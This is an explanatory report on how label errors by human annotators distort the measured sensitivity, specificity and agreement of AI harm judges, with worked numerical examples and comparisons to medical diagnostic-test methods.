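# Imperfect human labels in the validation of AI harm judges

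## What does it mean to validate an AI harm judge against human labels?

An AI harm judge is a model that reads the output of another AI model and labels it harmful or harmless. Researchers and companies use harm judges because safety tests produce far more responses than people could read. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) describes their use in offline benchmarks, in automated red-teaming (where one system searches for prompts that make another misbehave) and in the guardrails that screen a deployed model's answers. Judges make mistakes, so anyone relying on one needs to find out how often. The usual way is to compare its labels with human labels, which researchers call validation.

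A judge can be quite simple. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which studies safety behaviour across languages, three general-purpose language models read a question and an answer, then reply YES if the content is harmless or NO if it is harmful. Under their instructions, refusals and incoherent text count as safe, and the majority verdict becomes the label. Other judges are classifiers that companies have trained for the task. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) describes Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as widely used; both label content safe or unsafe. Judges also run in live services. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude assess each conversation right after responding. The method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged as potentially harmful,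 at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, so its reliability depends on the classifier's accuracy.

The resulting counts can inform both release decisions and public claims about safety. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety evaluations inform whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company also advises developers to validate AI graders against human experts. The headline claim of OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is that an update cut undesired responses by 65 to 80%. Such a claim compares the rates before and after an update, and both rates depend on who or what scored the responses.

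The choice of judge can greatly change the measured rate of harmful responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with the majority label of human annotators on the same 596 model responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the responses that the annotators called harmful, and the weakest general-purpose model caught 6%. The published precision and recall imply that the annotators called about 270 responses (45%) harmful, while the classifier flagged about 53% and the weakest judge about 3%. Someone who had only the weakest judge's verdicts could not tell from the 3% figure that it was far too low. All four judges are small models by the standards of 2026, and stronger ones may well differ less.

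### Sensitivity, specificity and the harm rate

A judge can miss harmful outputs or flag harmless ones, and each kind of error requires a separate measure. *Sensitivity*, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge marks as harmful. *Specificity* is the share of truly harmless outputs that the judge marks as harmless.

The *harm rate* is the share of outputs in a stated set that are truly harmful, which medicine calls prevalence. It depends on which outputs are in the set, but not on the judge. Half of a collection of responses to deliberate attacks may be harmful, while ordinary traffic contains very little harm. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* relays OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning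 or intent. This is a share of users rather than outputs, and the model may have answered all of them well, but it gives an idea of how rare even the occasions for one serious kind of harm can be.

Suppose, as a running example, that a model has produced 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are truly harmful and 9,500 harmless. The harm rate is 5%. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% labels them all:

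| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks harmful | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Judge marks harmless | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 925 outputs. Anyone who took its verdicts at face value would announce a harm rate of 9.25%, nearly double the true one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the classical relation behind this, which in words runs:

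share flagged = sensitivity × harm rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − harm rate)

In this example, the judge flags 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0925 of all outputs. The second term, which counts false alarms, is larger than the first, so more than half of the judge's flags are wrong. The judge wrongly flags only 5% of harmless outputs, but there are nineteen harmless outputs for every harmful one.

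Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a harm judge when most outputs are harmless. The judge is right on 9,475 outputs, or 94.75%, but a judge that called every output harmless would be right 95% of the time and would be useless. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) likewise warns that a judge grading answers as correct or incorrect will look accurate if most answers are correct and it accepts nearly everything. Validation therefore needs both sensitivity and specificity.

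### An ordinary validation

The columns of the table above show the truth, which no researcher has. A validation puts human labels in its place.

Validation begins with a sample, because labelling all 10,000 outputs by hand would make the judge unnecessary. A random sample of 200 from the running example would contain about ten harmful outputs, so each additional one the judge missed would lower its estimated sensitivity by about ten percentage points. Researchers therefore often include more harmful outputs than a random sample would contain. The human check in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) covers 185 responses and oversamples unsafe outcomes. *When Safety Speaks a Language* uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language, and finds about 94% agreement between judges and humans.

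Oversampling is sensible, but at that stage nobody knows which outputs are harmful, and a researcher who uses the judge's own verdicts to choose the sample can get biased estimates. Suppose a researcher samples 100 outputs that the judge flagged and 100 that it passed. In the running example, about 49 of the flagged outputs are truly harmful, compared with an average of about 0.5 of the passed outputs. Even with perfect human labels, the raw percentages from this sample would be about 99% for sensitivity and 66% for specificity, when the true values are 90% and 95%. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes, 925 and 9,075, corrects the bias. Medical statisticians call this a form of verification bias, and the *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, warns that the simple formulas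 fail for such designs.

A validation sample made up of obvious cases also gives misleading results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) cites a review of 184 medical studies in which designs that recruited patients and healthy controls separately tended to overstate a test's performance threefold, compared with designs that drew everyone from one population. The separately recruited groups were too easy to tell apart. A harm judge tested only on bomb recipes and cake recipes will look better than it is for the same reason.

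Next, people label the sample under a written policy that defines what counts as harmful. They have to use the same policy as the judge, because otherwise a disagreement may only show that the human and the judge followed different rules. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025), two annotators labelled 200 responses with the judge's four-category rubric and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Their final labels matched the judge's on 93.5% of responses.

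The labellers should not see the judge's verdicts while they work. In medicine, *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains that assessors who know the result of the new test may let it guide them, which makes the measured accuracy too high. The annotator in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* did not see the judge's verdicts, and neither did the two experts in *MHSafeEval* (2026), who marked 100 counselling dialogues as harmful or not harmful.

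The researcher then cross-tabulates the two sets of labels in a two-by-two table. The FDA guidance gives an example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition. The new test is positive for 44 of the 51, so its estimated sensitivity is 44/51, or 86.3%. It is negative for 168 of the 169 patients without the condition, which gives a specificity of 99.4%. The calculation is the same for a harm judge, but outputs replace patients, and the human label determines which column each output belongs in. The human label against which the researcher scores the judge, whether single or combined, is called the *reference label*.

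Eiras and colleagues scored four judges in this way on 100 responses, half of them harmful by the majority vote of three annotators. WildGuard missed 2% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless ones, for a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 88%. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. With only 50 harmful responses, WildGuard's 2% is one response. Small numbers create considerable uncertainty even in the FDA's example, where the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 74.3% to 93.2%. A larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't correct for mistakes in the reference labels, which push the estimate in the same direction regardless of sample size.

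*MHSafeEval* shows why it is important to read the whole table. Its judge caught between 91.5% and 95.2% of the dialogues that the experts called harmful, but Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The sample came from a benchmark of harmful counselling, so the most likely explanation is that the experts called few dialogues harmless and the judge did badly on those few. The paper interprets its results as strong alignment with the experts, which they support for sensitivity but hardly for specificity.

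### The reference standard and the "gold standard"

The terms sensitivity and specificity come from medicine, where the biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced them in 1947. Medical researchers run a new test, the *index test*, and a *reference standard* on the same patients and compare the results. When researchers validate a harm judge, the judge is the index test and the human label stands in for the reference standard.

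The FDA guidance defines a reference standard as the "best available method" for establishing whether a patient has the condition. The definition does not require the method to be free of error, and the guidance expressly mentions reference standards that are wrong for a non-negligible percentage of patients. Doctors often call the reference standard the *gold standard*, which suggests perfection to an outsider. The expression comes from the monetary gold standard, which was long disputed and eventually replaced by a better system. In *The gold standard*, Claassen (2005) describes a gold standard as the time-honoured alternative that a field currently accepts, and argues that medical scientists have become confused about the term. In the common medical sense, a gold standard is the best test currently available. The HTA Glossary's *reference standard* entry lists "gold standard" as a synonym,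 but Cohen and colleagues reserve the phrase for a reference standard without errors.

Pavlou and colleagues point out that the calculation assumes the reference standard is 100% accurate, so every disagreement counts as an error by the index test, although reference standards that classify every patient correctly are rare. If the comparison method does not qualify as a reference standard, the FDA tells researchers in its guidance to compute the same percentages but call them "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", since "two tests could agree and both be wrong". Whether a method qualifies depends on opinion and practice in the medical community.

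The same question applies to a crowd worker's verdict on a chatbot's answer, but researchers who study AI judges often skip it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), for example, describes its calibration data as outputs whose true label is known from human annotation. Many doctors would not claim that much for a biopsy. Doctors may also learn who was right months later, when the illness becomes obvious. Waiting seldom makes it clearer whether a paragraph breaks a content policy, so researchers can only ask more people.

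The running example therefore needs a labeller who makes mistakes. Let one person label all 10,000 outputs with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller marks harmful | 450 | 285 | 735 |
| Labeller marks harmless | 50 | 9,215 | 9,265 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

This labeller finds harm as often as the judge does and raises fewer false alarms. But the *labelled harm rate*, the share of outputs that the reference labels call harmful, is 7.35%, almost 50% higher than the true rate of 5%. Real labellers may be better or worse than this one, but their mistakes can also change the judge's measured accuracy even if the judge doesn't change.

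Both tables assume that every output is either harmful or harmless under the policy, whether or not anyone labels it correctly. Without this assumption, it would make no sense to speak of a labeller's sensitivity or mistakes. But it may not hold. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, two annotators labelled 300 responses and reached a kappa of 0.59 when choosing between safe and unsafe, but only 0.29 when choosing among four categories. The paper concludes that the line between partial and full harm is subjective. This report returns to the assumption later, after covering the simpler case in which there is a right answer and the labeller misses it.

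## How often are human labels of harm wrong, and in what ways?

The labeller in the running example passes 50 harmful outputs and flags 285 harmless ones, so 3.35% of their labels are wrong. Researchers can't calculate this error rate from real labels alone, so they report how often labellers disagree, or they reread the disputed outputs and decide who was right. Disagreement rates can miss many errors, and the result of rereading depends on who does it.

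### Where wrong labels come from

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give three reasons why annotators disagree about safety: some get the task wrong, the policy is ambiguous, or they hold different values. Annotators can get the task wrong through a slip, a misreading or a gap in knowledge. These differences matter when several people label the same outputs, because some of these mistakes are random and others recur across annotators.

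A slip is a wrong label from someone who knows the rule and could have applied it. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, give a likely example. Four annotators had a written definition of hate speech that included calling disabled people a burden on society. Three flagged a request for a post arguing that people with disabilities burden the economy, and one did not. Fatigue makes slips more common, but it usually affects different people on different outputs. Slips are therefore close to random, and a second label will expose most of them. An exception is a long or confusing output in which every annotator misses the same detail.

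Misreading the instructions produces a more regular error. In DICES, a public dataset, 123 people were asked to rate the safety of the chatbot's response, not the user's message, in each of 350 conversations. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters consistently marked a conversation as unsafe when the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot had answered safely. They were apparently rating the whole exchange. Because everyone who understands the task this way makes the same mistake on every such conversation, collecting more labels from the same people cannot fix it, but clearer instructions can.

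Errors caused by missing expertise also tend to recur across labellers. One of Berlin and Swanda's four annotators did not label a request for instructions to make nitazenes as non-violent crime. Berlin and Swanda believe the annotator mistook it for a matter of chemical weapons, but nitazenes are synthetic opioids, and the definition of non-violent crime covers drug manufacture. Someone without a background in chemistry could easily make the same mistake. A labeller who cannot program cannot tell whether attack code would work, and one who reads a language poorly may miss a threat in it. People with similar backgrounds lack similar knowledge, so hiring more of them may only repeat the same wrong labels. Measuring the problem directly would require having specialists relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels, then counting how many they overturn.

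It is not always clear whether raters disagree because some know more than others. In one DICES conversation, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which looked like medical advice. College-educated raters labelled it unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. Oesterling and colleagues present this as a difference in perspective between groups, but it could also reflect what the raters knew about medicine or how they understood the task.

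Finally, the policy may not decide the case, so labellers can disagree without anyone being wrong. Berlin and Swanda's definition of hate speech did not address genocide denial. When one of four annotators flagged a request for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian Genocide was grossly inflated, they attributed the split to this gap in their definition. The wording of a policy can affect a large share of labels. When GPT-5.4 applied different definitions of non-violent crime to the same 392 conversations, pairs of definitions gave different labels on 21% to 59% of them. For hate speech, which most definitions describe in much the same way, the figure was at most 2%.

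### Three annotators against three models

Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, compared how consistently people and AI models apply detailed policies, which they call constitutions. Each constitution defines one category of harm through required elements, exclusions and worked examples, and the one for harassment runs to over 300 lines. Annotators and models read the same constitutions and labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. They then counted how often three annotators, and separately three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1), failed to reach a unanimous label. The labels concern intent (whether someone in the conversation is trying to cause or obtain harm), so the results may not carry over exactly to labels of whether a model's output is harmful.

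| Category | Three annotators not unanimous | Three models not unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |

The models were more consistent in every category, but the gap was large only for non-violent crime. One recurring dispute may explain much of that gap. Three of the four annotators did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free, although the constitution explicitly covers piracy. The authors count 100 similar cases, about a quarter of the sample. They suspect that the annotators did not regard piracy as a real crime and followed their intuition instead of the constitution.

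In 91 cases, the majority of annotators disagreed with the majority of models about intent. Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 and describe two kinds of annotator error. First, annotators treated the categories as mutually exclusive. For instance, once they had labeled a conversation as financial harm, they did not consider whether it was also a non-violent crime. Second, they flagged content that looked harmful on the surface, such as death threats with no identifiable target or political criticism of public figures, without checking whether it met the constitution's conditions. Both errors were systematic, and because each affected at least two of the three annotators in a case, a majority vote did not remove them.

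However, the authors themselves decided that the annotators were wrong, and they judged by constitutions that their own method had produced. AI models also help to write these constitutions, which might make them easier for other models to follow. In addition, three models can agree unanimously and still be wrong if they share a bias. In *StereoTales*, by Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), 247 people in the UK and 23 AI models rated the harmfulness of various stereotypes. Models from different companies departed from the human ratings in the same ways, underrating the harm of stereotypes about age, religion and immigration status, among others, and overrating it for gender. The human panel came from a single country, so its ratings aren't definitive either.

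Another part of Berlin and Swanda's paper instead treats the annotators' labels as correct and scores the constitution against them. The first harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures, and under it the model missed 65% of the conversations that the annotators called harassment. Of the 26 misses, 17 were requests to fabricate defamatory content about named politicians. All four annotators had agreed on 23 of the 26. Berlin and Swanda later revised the constitution using other data, and the share of misses fell to 48%. Disagreements about politicians therefore count as annotator errors in one analysis and as constitution errors in the other. The two analyses may still be consistent, since fabricating a scandal is worse than criticism. But any human error rate quoted from this study assumes that the constitution is correct.

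In *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators labelled 500 responses from models that handle text, images and sound, and the paper treated their majority verdict as the truth. The majority verdict of five AI judges on whether a response was harmful matched it 89.6% of the time. The paper then sorted 39 disagreements, although an agreement rate of 89.6% on 500 responses should leave 52. It classified 61.5% as involving borderline severity, 25.6% as dependent on cultural context and 12.8% as genuine errors by the AI judges. These categories cover all 39 cases and leave out human error, because the paper's method made the human majority correct by definition.

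### Disagreement, error and Cohen's kappa

Disagreement rates don't require anyone to decide who was right, and they do say something about errors. If an output is either harmful or harmless and two people give it opposite labels, exactly one of them is wrong. If they give it the same label, both are right or both are wrong. Therefore

average error rate = ½ × disagreement rate + share of outputs on which both are wrong

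If two people label the running example, each with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 6.4% of the outputs and are both wrong on about 0.14%. Their average error rate is half the first figure plus the second, or 3.35%. In real data, only the disagreement rate is visible. Half of it is a minimum for the average error rate, but there is no corresponding maximum, because the labels don't show how often both people made the same mistake.

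Similarly, when three annotators disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Berlin and Swanda's three annotators disagreed on 30.1% of conversations for non-violent crime. If the constitution gives one correct label for every conversation, the average annotator mislabelled at least 10% of all conversations in this category. For harassment and hate speech, the minimum is about 1%.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots for subtler harms, namely flattering users, posing as human and encouraging emotional dependence. Two annotators labelled each response, and they disagreed on 11% of 90 responses in one study and 13% of 180 in another. If every response has one correct label, the annotators' average error rate was at least about 6% in the first study and 7% in the second.

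In a larger estimate, Oesterling and colleagues suggest that 3,000 to 6,000 labels in BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, could change if different people labelled it again. They did not have people relabel it, but had five AI models label responses about drugs and weapons from the dataset. Pairs of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of these responses. Oesterling and colleagues infer that people would probably disagree more, because earlier research found that AI annotators disagree less than human ones. Other evidence on whether people disagree more than models is mixed. Berlin and Swanda's annotators disagreed more often than their models, but in Huang and colleagues' data, pairs of AI judges disagreed on 14% to 26% of responses, more than the human annotators did on smaller samples. The answer seems to depend on the task and the models.

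Many papers report Cohen's kappa instead of a disagreement rate. Its formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two labellers would reach if each kept their own share of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. In the running example, each labeller marks 7.35% of outputs as harmful. By chance they would both say "harmful" on 0.5% of outputs and both say "harmless" on 85.8%, for a total of 86.4% after rounding. They actually agree on 93.6%. Kappa is their agreement beyond chance (93.6 − 86.4 = 7.2 points) divided by the most that was possible (100 − 86.4 = 13.6 points), which is 0.53, or about half.

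This makes kappa useful for spotting labellers who agree only because nearly everything is harmless. But it is not an error rate, and it can't be converted into one without further information. Let the same two people label a different set in which half the outputs are harmful, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before:

| | 5% of outputs harmful | 50% of outputs harmful |
|---|---|---|
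| Wrong labels per person | 3.35% | 6.5% |
| Disagreement between the two | 6.4% | 11.9% |
| Chance agreement | 86.4% | 50.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.76 |

Only the mix of outputs has changed, but each person now makes almost twice as many mistakes, and kappa rises from 0.53 to 0.76. On a common scale for interpreting kappa, their agreement has improved from "moderate" to "substantial".

Comparing kappas alone can mislead readers about where an AI judge agrees with human labels more often. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, compared a judge with the human labels in two safety datasets. The two agreed on 93.0% of items in WildGuardMix, with a kappa of 0.77. In PKU-SafeRLHF they agreed on slightly fewer, 92.0%, but kappa was higher, at 0.84. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 70% for WildGuardMix and 50% for PKU-SafeRLHF, probably because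 one label is much more common than the other in WildGuardMix.

### Is a judge good enough if it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other?

Researchers often defend an AI judge by showing that its agreement with people is close to the agreement between people. The comparison is attractive because it seems to set a realistic standard: if two careful people can't agree more than 90% of the time, it would be unfair to ask more of a judge. Two studies from 2026 report the necessary figures, here as Cohen's kappa:

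| Study | Material | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | first study, 90 responses | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Huang and colleagues | second study, 180 responses | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Li and colleagues | final answers | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Li and colleagues | reasoning before the answer | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Huang and colleagues conclude from their first study that their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The study covered only 90 responses, so the agreement rate between annotators is uncertain by about six percentage points in either direction. Kappa for individual pairs of annotators ranged from 0.63 to 0.93.

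The second study took 20 responses for each of nine kinds of behaviour, and the overall gap was slightly larger than in the first. For some behaviours it was much larger. When deciding whether a chatbot had flattered the user, annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time and with the judge only 70% of the time. On whether the chatbot spoke in an artificially human way, the judge agreed with annotators more often (82.5%) than they agreed with each other (75%). Twenty responses per behaviour is too few for firm conclusions, but the overall kappa can hide a weakness on one type of harm.

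The judge also had an advantage, because Huang and colleagues revised their scoring instructions until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading of each rule. The annotators worked from the same text. With the same instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro (kappa 0.59) and GPT-5.4 (kappa 0.44) did worse than Claude in the second study. This comparison doesn't show whether the instructions suited Claude better or Claude is simply the better judge.

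*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It studies models that write out their reasoning before answering, and uses two AI judges to score both the reasoning and the answer. Three people scored 80 texts under the same twenty safety principles as the judges. The judges agreed with the people more closely than the people agreed with each other, and the paper concludes that the judges are a reliable proxy for human safety judgements. The sample's 1,600 scores come from only 80 texts, with twenty scores each, so they provide much less independent evidence than 1,600 unrelated scores would.

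A judge that agrees with people better than they agree with each other may be making fewer mistakes than they do. For example, the two labellers from the half-harmful set have a kappa of 0.76 with each other. A judge that was always right would reach 0.87 with each of them, because only the labeller's mistakes would cause disagreement.

The judge may instead reproduce the most common human reading, including its mistakes. Suppose 100 requests like the one for a pirated film all break the policy, and each person independently has a 75% chance of passing each one. Two people will agree on 62.5 of the 100 on average, because both will pass about 56 and both will flag about 6. A judge that wrongly passes all 100 will agree with each person on 75 on average, so it easily meets the standard of human agreement. A judge that correctly flags all 100 will fail that standard, because it will agree with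 each person on only 25.

*Shared errors* are mistakes that the judge and the labellers make on the same outputs more often than they would by chance. They are likely because AI models learn from text that people wrote, and developers often train them on human safety labels, so a judge may well pick up the common view that piracy is harmless. A judge and a labeller can also misread the same unclear sentence in a policy.

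Shared errors can leave the agreement figures unchanged. In the running example, the two labellers have a kappa of 0.53 with each other, and the judge has a kappa of 0.46 with each of them if its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. If 200 of the outputs that all three called harmless are in fact harmful, no label changes, so both kappas stay the same. But the set then contains 700 harmful outputs instead of 500, and the judge catches 450 of them, so its sensitivity is 64% instead of 90%.

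## How do label errors change the judge's measured accuracy?

A researcher validating the judge from the running example knows which outputs the labeller marked as harmful, but not which ones actually are. The researcher therefore computes the judge's *apparent sensitivity and specificity*, which are calculated as if every reference label were correct. The judge actually catches 90% of harmful outputs and passes 95% of harmless ones. Measured against this labeller's labels, it appears to catch only 57% of harmful outputs, even though the labeller is right about 96.65% of all outputs.

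### When judge and labeller err independently

The result depends on how often the judge and the labeller make mistakes on the same outputs. The simplest assumption is *conditional independence*: among outputs with the same true status, the judge's errors are unrelated to the labeller's. The judge then flags 90% of the harmful outputs that the labeller caught and 90% of those that the labeller missed. It also flags 5% of harmless outputs, whatever the labeller thought of them. On average, this gives:

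| | Labeller marks harmful | Labeller marks harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful, judge flags | 405 | 45 |
| Truly harmful, judge passes | 45 | 5 |
| Truly harmless, judge flags | 14.25 | 460.75 |
| Truly harmless, judge passes | 270.75 | 8,754.25 |
| Total | 735 | 9,265 |

The researcher sees only the human labels and the judge's verdicts. The judge flags about 419 of the 735 outputs labeled harmful, so its apparent sensitivity is 57.0%. It passes about 8,759 of the 9,265 labeled harmless, so its apparent specificity is 94.5%.

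Nearly all of the drop in measured sensitivity comes from the 285 harmless outputs that the labeller flagged by mistake. The judge correctly passes about 271 of them, and the researcher counts each one as a missed harm. The labeller wrongly flags only 3% of harmless outputs, but there are 9,500 harmless outputs and only 500 harmful ones, so these mistakes make up 39% of the outputs labelled harmful. The labeller's 50 missed harms have much less effect because they are a small share of the 9,265 outputs labelled harmless. They lower the judge's measured specificity by about half a percentage point.

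Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive the general formulas for medical tests. Let π be the harm rate, Se_J and Sp_J the judge's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se_L and Sp_L the labeller's. Under conditional independence:

apparent sensitivity = [π × Se_J × Se_L + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_J) × (1 − Sp_L)] ÷ [π × Se_L + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_L)]

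apparent specificity = [(1 − π) × Sp_J × Sp_L + π × (1 − Se_J) × (1 − Se_L)] ÷ [(1 − π) × Sp_L + π × (1 − Se_L)]

The numerator of the first formula is the share of outputs that the judge and the human labeller both flag, which includes harmful outputs that both catch and harmless ones that both flag by mistake. The denominator is the labelled harm rate. In the running example, the formula gives (0.0405 + 0.0014) ÷ 0.0735, or 57.0%. The second formula does the same for outputs that both pass.

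A rearrangement makes the loss easier to see:

apparent sensitivity = Se_J − (share of "harmful" labels that are wrong) × (Se_J + Sp_J − 1)

apparent specificity = Sp_J − (share of "harmless" labels that are wrong) × (Se_J + Sp_J − 1)

Statisticians call the last bracket Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate. The judge in the running example has an index of 0.85, so its measured sensitivity falls by 38.8% × 0.85, or 33 percentage points.

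As long as the judge is better than chance and the errors are independent, wrong labels can only lower its apparent accuracy. Subtil and colleagues point out that a useful test's apparent sensitivity is correct only if the reference, here the human labels, contains no false alarms. If the labeller caught all 500 harmful outputs but still wrongly flagged 285 harmless ones, the judge's apparent sensitivity would rise only from 57.0% to 59.1%. If the labeller instead still missed 50 harmful outputs but cut false alarms to 95, apparent sensitivity would rise to 75.2%. When harm is rare, a validation team gains more from reducing labellers' false alarms than from eliminating their misses.

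Even a perfect judge would have an apparent sensitivity of only 61.2%, because it would flag the 450 harmful outputs that the labeller caught but pass the 285 harmless outputs that the labeller wrongly flagged.

Medical researchers face the same problem. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, studied five tests for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, in 623 patients. The usual reference test is culture, which means growing the bacteria from a stool sample, but they are fragile and don't always grow. Using a statistical model that allowed for errors in every test, the researchers estimated culture's sensitivity, the share of infections it detects, at 82.1%. When a newer test detects an infection that culture missed, scoring it against culture counts the result as a false positive. Compared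 with the model's estimates, scoring against culture understated both the sensitivity and the specificity of the other tests. The model's estimates depend on its assumptions, since nobody knew for certain which patients were infected.

### The same judge on a different mix of outputs

True sensitivity and specificity can stay fixed while the harm rate changes, but apparent sensitivity and specificity can't. The next table keeps the judge and the labeller exactly as before and changes only the share of harmful outputs:

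| Harm rate | Share of "harmful" labels that are wrong | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.7% | 24.8% | 94.9% |
| 5% | 38.8% | 57.0% | 94.5% |
| 20% | 11.8% | 80.0% | 92.9% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 87.3% | 87.1% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 89.7% | 54.1% |

If half the outputs are harmful, the judge's apparent sensitivity and specificity are both about 87%, fairly close to the true values. At a harm rate of 1%, the judge appears to miss three quarters of all harmful outputs. As harm becomes rarer still, apparent sensitivity falls towards 5%, the judge's false-alarm rate, because almost every "harmful" label is then a mistake and the judge flags only 5% of harmless outputs. In a set consisting mostly of successful attacks, apparent specificity falls sharply instead, because the harmful outputs that the labeller missed make up a large share of the few labelled "harmless".

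A company could therefore validate a judge on a test set in which half the items are harmful, repeat the test on ordinary traffic and conclude that the judge had deteriorated from 87% to 57%, even though neither the judge nor the labeller had changed. Real traffic may also contain harder cases, which would lower the judge's true accuracy. The two apparent figures don't show how much of the drop comes from each cause.

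Weighting a sample doesn't correct for label errors. If a researcher oversamples the judge's flags, weighting the groups by their real sizes removes the sampling bias. But if the labels come from the imperfect labeller, the weighted estimate of sensitivity is 57.0%, not 90%. The weights restore the true mix of outputs, and with it the large share of wrong labels in the "harmful" column.

The FDA guidance demonstrates this effect with its example of 220 patients, this time using an imperfect comparison method. The new test is positive for 40 of the 44 patients whom the comparison method calls positive, or 90.9%. The guidance then quadruples the number of people without the condition, from 169 to 676, and keeps both methods' error rates the same. The comparison method's false positives rise from 4 to 16, so it now calls 56 patients positive. The new test is positive for only 43 of them, or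 76.8%.

### When judge and labeller make the same mistakes

The 90.9% in that example is too high, because the new test's true sensitivity is 86.3%. Independent errors could not have raised its score, but both methods missed the same six patients, when independent errors would give about one and a half shared misses. The comparison method labeled those six negative, so the new test's sensitivity calculation left them out.

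Shared errors can do much more for the judge in the running example. Its true accuracy stays the same, so it still catches 450 of the 500 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 harmless ones. The only change is in which outputs it gets wrong. It now catches 436.5 of the 450 harmful outputs that the labeller catches, and it flags 250 of the 285 harmless outputs that the labeller wrongly flags:

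| | Labeller marks harmful | Labeller marks harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful, judge flags | 436.5 | 13.5 |
| Truly harmful, judge passes | 13.5 | 36.5 |
| Truly harmless, judge flags | 250 | 225 |
| Truly harmless, judge passes | 35 | 8,990 |
| Total | 735 | 9,265 |

The judge now agrees with the labeller on 686.5 of 735 "harmful" outputs and 9,026.5 of 9,265 "harmless" ones. Its apparent sensitivity is 93.4% and its apparent specificity 97.4%, both above the true values. Most of the increase comes from harmless outputs. If their errors were independent, the judge and the labeller would both wrongly flag 14 of these outputs. Here they both wrongly flag 250, and the researcher counts each one as a correct detection.

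In the formulas, Subtil and colleagues account for shared errors by adding one term to each apparent figure:

added to apparent sensitivity: [π × ξ + (1 − π) × ε] ÷ labelled harm rate

added to apparent specificity: [π × ξ + (1 − π) × ε] ÷ (1 − labelled harm rate)

The covariance ξ is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge and the human label both mark as harmful, minus the share expected under independence (Se_J × Se_L). The covariance ε is the share of truly harmless outputs that both mark as harmful, minus the expected (1 − Sp_J) × (1 − Sp_L). In the example, ξ is 0.873 − 0.81 = 0.063 and ε is 0.0263 − 0.0015 = 0.0248. Together they add 36.4 points to apparent sensitivity and 2.9 points to apparent specificity.

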